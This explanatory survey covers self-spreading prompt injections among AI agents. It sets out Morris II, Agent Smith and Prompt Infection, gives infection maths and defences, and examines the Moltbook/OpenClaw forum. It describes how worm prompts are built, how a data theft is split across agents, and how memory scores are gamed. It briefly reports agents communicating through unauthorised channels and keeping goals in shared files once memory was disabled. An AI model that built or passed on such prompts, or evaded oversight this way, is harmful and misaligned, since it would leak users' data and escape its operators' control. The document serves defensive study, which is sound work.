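# How malicious instructions spread between AI agents, and how compromised agents act together

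## How an instruction passes from one AI agent to another

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending messages, editing files, running code and browsing websites. As it works through the steps of a task, it reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, including emails, web pages and program output. More and more of that text comes from other agents, which divide up software projects, leave each other notes and answer each other's emails. An instruction that one agent wrongly accepts can therefore appear in the text that the next agent reads.

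Computer security has dealt with programs that copy themselves from machine to machine since the Morris worm of 1988. The first well-known counterpart for language models was Morris II, a laboratory attack named after the worm. In Morris II, an attacker planted the instruction. In other cases, the agents develop an unwanted aim themselves and share it over the same routes. In both cases, an agent is compromised if it pursues an aim that neither its user nor its developer gave it.

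### What an agent reads

A language model works only from its context window, the text it processes each time it produces output. According to *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a test of attacks on a live agent, this context contains the developer's standing rules, the user's request, the record of the agent's own messages and actions, and any outside content the agent has received, including documents, emails and group-chat messages. The model processes all of this and proposes either a reply or a tool call. Software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model then processes the whole context again. A web page fetched at step three can therefore still be in the context at step twenty, along with the user's request.

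Developers try to keep the sources apart with role tags, which label each piece of text as system rules, user request, the model's own reasoning or tool output. Training teaches the model to obey some of these and to treat tool output only as information. But the tags are part of the same stream as the text they label. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database, which can keep commands and stored data apart so that it never runs what a visitor types into a form. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model receives both requests as tokens in the same stream. *LLMs' Data-Control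 Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could operate the switch by whistling. The phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. David C thinks language models may never get a fix that complete.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much models rely on the tags to identify who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the tags apart. Then they put user tags around a whole conversation that included a model's reasoning. In the small open model gpt-oss-20b, the probe still scored the reasoning at 85% as the model's own and 2% as user text, so the style of the text had more influence than its tag. Across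 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the speaker to 70% where it measured the most.

### One injection, two agents

A prompt injection is text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction, although the instruction came from neither its user nor its developer. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks an agent to research apartments that meet certain criteria. One listing contains an instruction for AI readers to pick that apartment whatever the user prefers. When the agent opens the listing, the instruction enters its context window alongside the user's criteria, and the agent puts the apartment at the top of the shortlist.

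A second agent might book viewings from that shortlist. If the shortlist only has the wrong apartment on top, the second agent books the wrong viewing, but it never sees the instruction and so can't pass it on. But the sentence in the listing might also ask readers to copy it into any notes they write. The first agent would then copy it into the shortlist, and the second agent would find it there, obey it, and copy it into a message to somebody else's agent. Such a sentence is a self-copying prompt, which is a prompt injection that also makes the agent reproduce it where other agents will read it. The part about favouring the apartment is the payload, and each passage from an affected agent to a new one is a hop.

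An agent can adopt the payload, the attacker's goal, without keeping enough of the copying instruction to pass it on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures this in a simulation of personal assistants whose users exchange ordinary files. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an average of 98% of assistants adopted the goal, and 71% also kept enough of the copying instruction to pass it on. The second figure was lower because assistants often kept the goal but reworded the rest.

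### The channels

A channel is any place where one agent's output becomes another's input. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems whose architecture copies text, by storing and returning it word for word, from those in which agents persuade other agents to repeat an idea. Software copies the text exactly every time, but an agent may refuse to repeat it, forget it or paraphrase it, so spread that depends on agents can fail at each hop.

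An instruction spreads by **direct message** only if the affected agent chooses to write it into a message, which software then delivers. Messaging between agents is common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a security review of 15 published AI trading systems, counts 10 that use it. Receiving agents can be very trusting. Zhao and colleagues posted instructions from an unverified participant in WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups, and the attacks worked on all five models they tried.

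**Shared or retrieved memory** can pass on an instruction without any agent deciding to repeat it. A retrieval system stores incoming text and later places matching passages in the context of whichever agent asks a related question. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* have only private memory and never talk to each other, so an instruction spreads only when an affected assistant saves it and later writes it into an unrelated file. Affected assistants reproduced the attacker's goal in 69% of the files they wrote, and the instruction word for word in 55%. In the main experiments, an outside service run by the attacker then restored the full wording. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that use memory to leave goals of their own for a later agent to pursue, even one built on a different model. When researchers switched off the memory tool, some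 of these agents used shared files instead.

A **start-up file** is a file an agent loads at the start of each session, typically to remember who it works for and how. An agent has to choose to write the instruction there only once. The software then reloads it every session, so the instruction outlasts the conversation that brought it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) compared start-up files in three open-source agent frameworks with task lists that the software loads during scheduled turns. Agents obeyed the task lists more often, which the paper attributes to the lists appearing where a user's request would, immediately before the model responds.

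**Installable skills and packages** spread through registries. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task, and everyone who installs it from a registry gets the same copy. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a skill's main text enters the agent's context when the agent judges the skill relevant to a request. The paper cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822, with 6.7 million installations in total, point the agent to untrusted instructions hosted elsewhere. Those instructions can change after someone has inspected the skill. Agents may then read skill text as trusted configuration, and *Poisoned Skills* (2026) found that susceptibility to this varied about fivefold between models. These findings concern one poisoned skill reaching many agents. For a chain to continue, an affected agent would have to publish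 or alter something itself. There is less evidence of this, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions an earlier experiment with skill files and social posts that never reached a second hop.

An agent posts once on a **public website**, and the site shows the same text to every visitor. In writing about its Atlas browser, OpenAI lists forums, social media posts, shared documents and calendar invites among the places where an agent may encounter untrusted instructions. People also pass on text that AI produces. For example, lawyers have put chatbot-invented citations in court filings, where other people's agents can read them.

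### When spread grows

Whether an instruction keeps spreading or dies out depends on two numbers. Let p be the probability that a contacted agent adopts the instruction and passes it on, and let k be the number of new agents that each affected agent contacts. Each affected agent then produces p × k new ones on average, and the spread grows when p × k is above 1. Epidemiologists call this product the reproduction number.

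We assume p = 0.16, which is about the success rate of a single injection in tests. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark across many models, reports an average success rate of 15.4% when measured by a fixed check and 19.6% when judged by a language model. This is a high estimate of p, because an agent can obey an injection without passing it on.

- If each affected agent meets 5 new ones, p × k is 0.8. One case leads to 0.8 new cases, those to 0.64, and the spread dies out. The whole chain averages five agents, including the first.
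- If each meets 10, p × k is 1.6. The tenth hop alone brings 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 new cases, and the total by then is about 290.

These are averages, and a chain that starts from one agent can have bad luck. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives the probability q that it dies out as the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

A chain dies out if each of the k contacts either fails, with probability 1 − p, or succeeds but starts a chain that itself dies out, with probability pq. For p = 0.16 and k = 10, q is about 0.31, so roughly three chains in ten die out even though p × k is well above 1.

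Spread depends only on the product of the injection success rate and k, the number of agents that read each message, so halving the success rate makes no difference if each message reaches twice as many agents. The lowest success rate in *LivePI* was 10.7%, for Claude Opus 4.6, and at that rate ten readers per message are enough to pass the threshold. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the number of other agents on the forum.

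The sum assumes that p is constant, that no agent recovers, and that fresh agents never run out. The first assumption is badly wrong. The 10.7% success rate in *LivePI* represents 18 of 169 attacks. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded, but only 3 of the 154 attacks by other routes did. Similarly, Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email failed against an agent that ran the same model and had explicit rules against obeying emails. Willison still warns that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The same model can therefore have a p near 1 in a group chat and near 0 by email. Nor does p fall steadily with each new release. In *INFUSE*, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano, although Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on another injection benchmark.

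Whether an attack keeps spreading also depends on how quickly operators clean up affected agents. The simple calculation assumes that each affected agent has only one round of k contacts. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks, instead assumes that an affected agent has k contacts in every cycle of interaction until someone cleans it up, and that operators clear 5% of infections per cycle. With p = 0.16 and k = 5, the spread in that model no longer dies out, but settles with about 91% of agents affected. If operators clear half of the infections each cycle, the spread dies out with the same p and k. The 0.8 in the example is therefore reassuring only if an affected agent has a single round of contacts.

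In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, with 30 assistants each, assistants affected early passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but this figure dropped below 1 as clean assistants became scarce. The spread was also very uneven, with 53% of affected assistants infecting no others and a single file accounting for 22 of 30 infections in one run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that real agents share servers and login credentials, and that defenders adapt. So the formula is better for comparing two safeguards than for forecasting an outbreak.

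### Spreading, coordinating and failing alike

Accounts of misbehaving agents often confuse the spread of instructions with coordination between agents, though the two call for different evidence. An instruction spreads when one agent takes it from another, and the evidence is a record showing that the second agent received the text before its behaviour changed. Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another's in pursuit of a common aim, for instance by dividing up work or pooling results. They need a channel to do this, but not a self-copying prompt. In the largest case so far, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the agents were OpenAI models under evaluation, and OpenAI says they communicated through unauthorised channels.

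Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake without any contact. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested this with a fake headline in a simulated stock market. Agents running a DeepSeek model all answered that they would sell, and 400 of them crashed the market in every run under the standard settings. No agent told another to sell, and each reacted sensibly to what it read, although their sales then lowered the prices the others saw. Giving the agents five different investor personalities cut the share of sell answers to 67%. With 200 agents, this reduced crashes from 93% of runs to 4%, but with 400 the market still crashed every time. Mixing models from different companies may help less than hoped, because their errors overlap. The review cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the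 same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Cutting off communication between agents is a fair way to distinguish spreading and coordination from identical mistakes that agents make independently, because only the mistakes continue. If a hundred agents use the same odd phrase, that is weak evidence of an infection until someone gives the same task to isolated copies of the model and checks whether they use the phrase too.

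## Self-copying prompts in the laboratory: Morris II, Agent Smith and Prompt Infection

Three studies from 2024 showed that an instruction can copy itself from one AI system to the next. One used email assistants, another used image-reading agents that chat in pairs, and the third used teams of agents that pass work along in sequence. In all three, the researchers planted the instruction themselves in systems they had built for the experiment.

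### Spreading through stored email

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm aimed at email assistants that draft messages using the user's old mail. Such an assistant stores each message in a database, and when the user asks for a draft, retrieval software adds the most similar stored messages to the model's context. This helps the model write about the user's clients and deadlines, but it also lets a stranger's email influence a draft addressed to somebody else. The attacker only has to send one email and doesn't need to know which model or retrieval software the recipient uses.

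The self-copying prompt in that email has three parts. The first is a jailbreak, text that gets a model to follow instructions it would otherwise refuse. The second tells the model to copy the whole prompt into its output. The third is the payload, which in the main experiments told the model to collect private details from the other emails in its context. The paper writes this as

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

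G is the model, ‖ means "followed by", j is the jailbreak, r is the copying instruction and m is the payload. Pre and suf are ordinary text before and after these three, and p₂ is whatever the payload produced, such as a list of phone numbers. Because j, r and m come out unchanged, one model's output works as the next model's input.

When the attacker's email arrives, the assistant only files it. Days later, the user might ask for a reply to a colleague on a similar subject. The retrieval software picks out the attacker's email along with some genuine ones, and the model writes a normal reply, then adds a copy of the prompt and the private details. If the user sends this, the colleague's assistant files it too and can then pass on the prompt in the same way. The attacker never receives the stolen details, because the model doesn't control who gets the email. Cohen and colleagues therefore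 describe the aim as embarrassing people by leaking their data to acquaintances. The leaked details are visible in the draft, so a user who reads it before sending might notice them.

To measure this, the researchers took 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose mail is a standard research dataset. Each employee's mailbox held 50 sent and 50 received messages, plus the worm. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 emails, consisting of replies, expanded versions of short drafts, and new emails based on a subject line. When the software retrieved 20 messages for each email, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts contained both private data and an exact copy of the prompt. Fewer of the new emails contained both, because a subject line alone seldom resembled the worm enough for the software to retrieve it.

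Retrieval depends heavily on how the worm's email begins. When the software retrieved 70% of the mailbox, a worm that opened with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron was retrieved 77.1% of the time, compared with 19.5% for one that opened with generic congratulations. The 20% success rate also depends heavily on mailbox size. Twenty messages are about a fifth of a mailbox of 101, so software that picked messages at random would also have found the worm about 20% of the time. In a mailbox of 20,000 messages, a random pick of 20 would find it once in a thousand drafts, and the attacker would have to guess well what the user writes about. But the worm stays in the database, so each new draft gives it another chance of being retrieved. At 20% per email, the spread grows if each affected user writes to more than five new people who use such an assistant before someone deletes the worm.

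A separate experiment tested whether the prompt survives repeated copying. The researchers drew 50 random orderings of the 20 employees and passed the worm along each one, which gave 20 hops per chain and 1,000 generated emails in total. They placed the worm in the model's context at every hop, so the results measure copying and data theft but not retrieval. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, success stayed above 90% until the eleventh hop and then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails were in the context. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at around 100% for all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. If the same share of copies failed at each hop, about 2% would have to fail each time to leave 64% after 20 hops.

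The prompt copied itself more reliably than it extracted accurate data. When email addresses were the only data requested, Gemini 1.5 Flash invented 26% of the addresses it listed when its context held ten emails, and 37% when it held a hundred. It often made up a plausible address from a person's name.

### Catching the copies

A self-copying prompt has to reappear in the model's output, so Cohen and colleagues built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, that compares each draft with every email the model read. It uses three standard measures of textual overlap, and a small classifier decides from the highest scores whether to warn the user. The detector needs no extra call to a language model. On test emails like those in its training data, it could catch every worm with false alarms on 1.5% of clean drafts.

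The paper's appendix shows how this changes with unfamiliar attacks and mail:

| Test material | Worms caught, standard setting | False alarms, standard setting | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same worm and type of mail as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Payload that makes the assistant write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Payload that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
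| Payload that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Twenty other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails instead of Enron's | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

A detector can stop an outbreak without catching every copy of a worm. Suppose each infected mailbox would otherwise infect four others. If users delete every draft that triggers a warning, a detector that catches 93.6% of copies cuts this to about 0.26, and the outbreak dies out. The standard setting therefore looks good enough for the attacks in the table, although false alarms on 12% of drafts would annoy people. Cohen and colleagues argue that the detector should catch every worm. By that standard the last column is very bad, because a warning on four drafts in five is useless. They didn't test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works, so it's unclear how well it would do against one.

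The first version of the study, which Cohen and colleagues released in March 2024, used the researchers' own emails and tested Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and the open model LLaVA. It also included a second kind of worm, hidden in an image attachment. This worm steered the assistant's decision about what to do with a message, so that the assistant forwarded it immediately instead of waiting for a related draft. The later version dropped the image worm and added the Enron tests and the detector.

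Cohen, Bitton and Nassi renamed the attack RAGworm and the detector DonkeyRail in the 2025 conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They estimate that each affected assistant compromises 20 others within one to three days, depending on how much email people send. The detector has a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and delays each draft by less than 40 milliseconds. Their code repository also lists a demonstration of the whole attack on Gemini Workspace, Google's assistant for office software, whereas the 2024 experiments used an email program that the researchers wrote themselves.

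### One image among a million agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied a different route, in which an image carries the infection. The agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images. Each agent had a short text memory, an album of up to ten images, and a role description drawn partly from a dataset of video-game characters.

In every round, the software randomly splits the agents into askers and answerers and pairs them up. The asker chooses what kind of picture to discuss, and retrieval software finds the closest match in the asker's album. The asker sends the picture with a question, and the answerer replies. The software saves the picture in the answerer's album and, if the album is full, discards its oldest picture.

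The researchers altered an ordinary image, changing either a thin border or all the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. They calculated the changes so that the retrieval software would select the image regardless of the asker's query, and so that both agents would produce a particular harmful sentence when shown it. An affected asker therefore keeps selecting the image, and each time a copy is added to another agent's album.

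Let c be the share of agents that have the image in their albums. The infection rate β is the probability that an asker with the image passes it to an answerer without it, and the recovery rate γ is the probability that an agent loses the image in a given round. In a random pair, the probability that the asker has the image and the answerer doesn't is c(1 − c). There are half as many pairs as agents, so the share of newly affected agents per round is βc(1 − c)/2, while a share γc recovers. For a large population, the next round's share is therefore

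c_next = c + βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

When the image is still rare, 1 − c is close to 1, so the share changes by about (β/2 − γ)c per round. It grows only if **β > 2γ**, which is the threshold between spread and recovery. The factor of 2 appears because an agent can infect others only as an asker, which is half the time. An agent keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and infects about β/2 others in each, so the reproduction number is β/(2γ), which exceeds 1 when β > 2γ.

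Above the threshold, the share settles where new infections balance recoveries. Setting β(1 − c)/2 equal to γ gives c = 1 − 2γ/β.

With the example values in the paper's appendix, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the image spreads because β is above the threshold of 0.2. The reproduction number is 4. If 1% of agents have the image, the next round adds 0.396 percentage points and removes 0.1, so the share rises to about 1.3%. Growth slows as clean agents become scarce, and the share levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Not every agent with the image misbehaves in a given round. If 95% do, 71.25% of all agents produce the harmful sentence. A defender could end this outbreak by cutting β to 0.2 or raising γ to 0.4.

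The number of infected agents grows exponentially at first, so population size has little effect on how long the infection takes to spread. With perfect transmission and no recovery, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

The million-agent result comes from a simulation. The agents ran a real model and produced real text, but they had no users, and their only job was to chat about pictures in random pairs. To save computation, the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums at the start, although the caption to the paper's opening figure describes starting with a single agent. Almost all the agents had misbehaved before round 32. By the paper's formula, spreading from one agent to 1,024 would have added about 14 rounds under perfect conditions. Starting with so many also removes the risk that the spread dies out early by chance.

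Most of the other experiments used 256 agents and started the attack from a single agent. In the harder setting, where agents gave longer and more varied answers, 81% of agents were misbehaving in round 16 and 98% in round 24 when the image had a six-pixel altered border. Shrinking the albums from ten images to two made agents lose the image sooner. In another set of runs with the same border width, this reduced the share misbehaving in round 16 from 78% to 54%, but the share still reached 90%, about five rounds later than with ten-image albums.

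In Agent Smith, an image with a four-pixel border still moved from album to album, but agents often stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. The researchers also tried ordinary written instructions, as text and as words inside a picture, and these infected no agents. The results are therefore evidence about images calculated for models the attacker already has, and only weak evidence of how easily text spreads. Mixing two models in the population didn't protect the agents, but the researchers had calculated the image to work on both.

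Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that keeps β at or below 2γ. *Cowpox* (2025) proposed the first such defence, a "cure" sample that agents retrieve and pass on in place of the harmful one. The researchers proved that, given enough rounds, the cure returns all affected agents to ordinary behaviour. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) objects that cured agents do not return to normal, because they all keep retrieving the cure, while healthy agents retrieve a variety of images. The cure also has to spread faster than the harmful image and displace it faster than reinfection brings it back. The paper instead proposes diagnosing affected agents and cleaning them individually.

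### Dividing up a data theft

In Agent Smith, software automatically saves the picture to the next album. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, argue that this isn't self-replication, and study text that the agents themselves must reproduce. They target teams in which each agent has its own job and tools, and only the first reads outside material. Such a team might seem safer than a single agent because the agent with database access never sees the attacker's document.

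The self-copying prompt has a part that makes an agent drop its assigned task, a payload with separate jobs for agents with different tools, a copying instruction, and a blank space where agents can store data for one another. In a data theft, an agent that reads web pages comes across the prompt and includes it in its output. The next agent, which can query the company's database, follows its part of the payload, writes the customer records into the blank space, and passes everything on. A third agent, which can write code but has no access to the database, receives the records in its input and writes a program that sends them to the attacker's server. An execution tool then runs the program. No single agent needs both access to private data and the means to send it out.

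In attacks that deliver scams, false content or links to malware, the last agent shows the user the harmful message but leaves out the copying instruction, so nothing else in the text looks unusual.

Lee and Tiwari tested these attacks on teams of agents using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 120 user requests involving emails, PDFs and web pages. Depending on the length of the chain, the first agent passed its work to up to four more agents (a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer). Every agent saw the full message history in one layout, but only the part from the agents just before it in the other. For comparison, they also tested an injection that lacked the copying instruction and only told the first agent to repeat a command to the second.

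- **With the full history**, self-copying raised the success of scams, malware links and false content by about 14% for GPT-4o and 209% for GPT-3.5. Data theft went differently. Self-copying helped in teams of three, but in larger teams the plain injection did better by about 8% on average, probably because copying a long prompt while also handling the data gave agents more to get wrong.
- **With partial histories**, self-copying succeeded about 20% less often than with the full history, since one agent that failed to pass on the prompt broke the chain. But the plain injection could hardly get past two agents, and a data theft needs at least three.

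The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5. Lee and Tiwari found that when attacks on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored them. This accounted for 66% of its failures with self-copying prompts, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5, which more often did nothing useful, made an error, or garbled the prompt. They conclude that GPT-4o is better at resisting attacks but more dangerous once compromised. The second claim is well supported, but the first isn't, because the percentages describe only failed attacks. A model can ignore most of the attacks that fail and still obey more attacks overall.

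In a further experiment, 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs in a simulated town, with one compromised from the start. All ten agents in the smallest town were affected after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number affected can at most double, so reaching every agent takes at least four turns in the smallest town and six in the largest. The number affected followed the same S-shaped curve as in Agent Smith, growing fast at first and more slowly as clean agents ran out.

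The spread depended on how the agents retrieved memories. Each agent retrieved only three at a time, chosen by relevance, recency and an importance score assigned by a language model. GPT-4o gave the self-copying prompt an average importance score of 1.94 out of 10, and at that score the spread died out after about three turns. When the prompt also manipulated the rating, its score rose to 10 and it spread to every agent. A memory system that didn't base importance scores on the memory's own text might have stopped the outbreak, even if no agent had learned to recognise an attack.

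### Labelling messages from other agents

Lee and Tiwari also tested a simple defence, LLM Tagging, in which software puts the sending agent's name at the start of every message so that the receiving agent doesn't mistake another agent's output for a user's request. On its own, this reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify the speaker more by a text's style than by its label.

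Combining the label with an older defence worked much better:

- With marking, which inserts a special symbol to separate agents' text from the user's, no attacks succeeded.
- With an added instruction never to modify the user's request, 3% succeeded.
- With the "sandwich" defence, which places the user's request around each earlier agent's response, 16% succeeded.

The zero offers only limited reassurance. Marking alone had also stopped every attack at first, but 76% got through once the researchers adapted the attack to it. The researchers wrote all their attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones may get past such defences. The tests do show that weak defences can combine into a strong one, at least against an attacker who hasn't prepared for the combination.

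### Small systems and old models

All three studies used small, artificial systems running models that companies have long since replaced, so their success rates are not a sound basis for predicting what would happen in an office full of current assistants. Morris II had to compete with only 100 other emails, and the researchers supplied the retrieval step in the 20-hop test. Agent Smith needed an image calculated for the exact models in use. Prompt Infection tested two models from one company, with only preliminary tests on Claude.

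Random pairing is also a poor model of how real agents communicate, but correcting for this doesn't always make spread less likely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* models an invented population with two classes of agents. The reproduction number within each class is below 1, but each class also infects the other, which raises the combined number to 1.092. A company that tested its email agents and its coding agents separately could therefore find both safe, even though an infection could spread through the two groups together.

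Newer models may accept fewer attacks than older ones but spread the ones they accept further. They can resist most injections, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. But a worm needs a model that can copy a long instruction accurately and carry out its payload, and more capable models tend to be better at this. GPT-4o, for example, garbled fewer prompts than GPT-3.5.

Researchers have since repeated parts of the work on newer and less artificial systems, which is the strongest reply to the objection. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports reproducing the Morris II email attack on more recent AI deployments. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that a single malicious email could be used to steal email information from Google's production Gemini assistant. The paper explains how an attacker could turn this into a worm by collecting contacts and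 emailing them the same prompt, but the researchers didn't run one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration of the same idea on coding assistants. The instruction persists and spreads through code repositories, which developers routinely share.

These are still demonstrations by researchers, and stealing an email subject line is far less serious than an outbreak. But they make it hard to attribute the 2024 results to one badly built email program or one vulnerable model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, which cites Morris II and Prompt Infection as earlier work, has since applied the idea to open-source agent frameworks.

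## Moltbook and OpenClaw: a public network of agents

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Within days, thousands of people had connected their agents to it. Those agents read posts by strangers, and many also had access to their owners' files and email. Security researchers soon found many planted instructions on the site, but no study has shown agents there obeying an instruction and passing it on to other agents that also obeyed it.

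### How an OpenClaw agent uses Moltbook

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, and some early reports use those names. Users install OpenClaw on their own computers, connect it to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and give it tasks through a messaging app.

An OpenClaw agent also acts without a request from its user. By default, the software wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist called the heartbeat (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). Moltbook comes as a skill that tells the agent to add an item to this checklist: fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. From then on, the agent regularly reads and answers strangers' posts.

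This also lets Moltbook's operators change what thousands of agents do by editing one file. After they redesigned the file in early March, daily posts halved. New posting limits took effect immediately, but agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until the operators made it an explicit step in the checklist. This fits the finding in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that agents obey scheduled task lists more readily than other start-up files.

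OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality, memory and checklist in start-up files on the user's machine, and the agent can edit them. Joining Moltbook involves such an edit, and a malicious post could contain instructions to make another. Users also tend to grant broad permissions. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, lists permissions to run terminal commands, read and change files, and use the owner's keys to services such as GitHub and Google Workspace. New skills come from ClawHub, a public registry where at first anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish. *AgentWorm* tested its self-spreading attacks on OpenClaw.

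### How many agents see a post

Most posts on Moltbook reached only a fraction of its agents, which limits k, the number of new agents that an affected agent can reach. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, an investigation by Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, found that agents usually fetched only the 15 newest posts in their feed. Cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds, so an ordinary post dropped out of view within ten minutes, and sometimes in less than one. If agents check in every 30 minutes at random times, a post visible for one minute reaches about 3% of them, and one visible for ten minutes reaches about 33%.

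By contrast, some posts stayed at the top of the "Hot" page for more than 17 days, and agents fetched them repeatedly. An instruction in one of those posts could have reached most of the active agents. But a new post had almost no chance of getting to the top. Zenity Labs estimated that it would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute.

### The open database

For a time, an attacker could have rewritten a popular post instead of competing for upvotes. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security firm's researchers found a database key in the website's public code within minutes. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who can see and change which records, but Moltbook had not set any. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

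Anyone with the key could read about 4.75 million records. These included the login token of every registered agent, which would let a stranger post in that agent's name. They also included about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone with the key could also change records, which Wiz confirmed by editing an existing post.

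Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's team secured the login tokens at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13, but strangers could still edit posts until 00:44. The last fix came at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and its operators reset every agent's token.

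Someone could have used this access to plant an instruction, but Wiz doesn't report any case of it. Still, nobody can be sure that all posts and votes from those days are genuine. The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script, so the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many were active or independent.

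### Hidden instructions in the posts

The most cited measurement of attacks on Moltbook comes from the Norwegian research institute Simula. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January. The posts made up nearly half of all those on the site at the time. The report counted 506 of them (2.6%) as prompt injections.

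Riegler and Gautam don't give an error rate or the exact rule they used to count a post. The filters they recommend look for calls to Moltbook's own functions, commands ready to run, and instructions hidden in markup tags, so they may have counted posts by searching for similar patterns. The account thehackerman wrote 60 of the 506 posts, and nearly all 60 were identical. The identical posts asked agents to upvote the post and follow another account, which is much less harmful than stealing a password.

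Other counts differ widely:

- 10a Labs, a security company, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), it reports that 1.48% were malicious, a category that includes scams as well as injections. Its more dramatic figure of 18.28% "harmful" posts consists mostly of manipulative rhetoric, a category that the company says may be too broad.
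- *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* puts injection attempts at about 10% of the posts and comments it examined.

A single operator could also change such percentages within an hour. 10a Labs attributes 7,179 posts on 31 January to thehackerman and a second account, probably run by the same person. Of these, 1,884 belonged to a campaign with a hidden instruction to upvote and follow. The two accounts published 4,999 of the 7,179 posts in a single minute. The share of malicious posts is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers, and an even poorer guide to how many agents obeyed.

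### Whether agents obeyed

*When Agents Talk* didn't try to measure whether the posts compromised any agents. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes posts designed to make agents with cryptocurrency wallets send money, but the researchers couldn't verify that any agent did so. Some agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found more generally that posts with risky instructions attracted more corrective replies than other posts did. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had no record of what agents did on their own machines, so it would have missed any agent that followed the instructions without commenting.

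The best evidence of obedience comes from Zenity Labs' other investigation, in which researchers tried to get agents to open a harmless link. They first tested posts on their own agents, which ran GPT-5.2 and Claude models. These agents largely ignored simple injections but responded well to stories about how agents work. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents in the Wild* that social engineering also far outperformed prompt injection on the live site.

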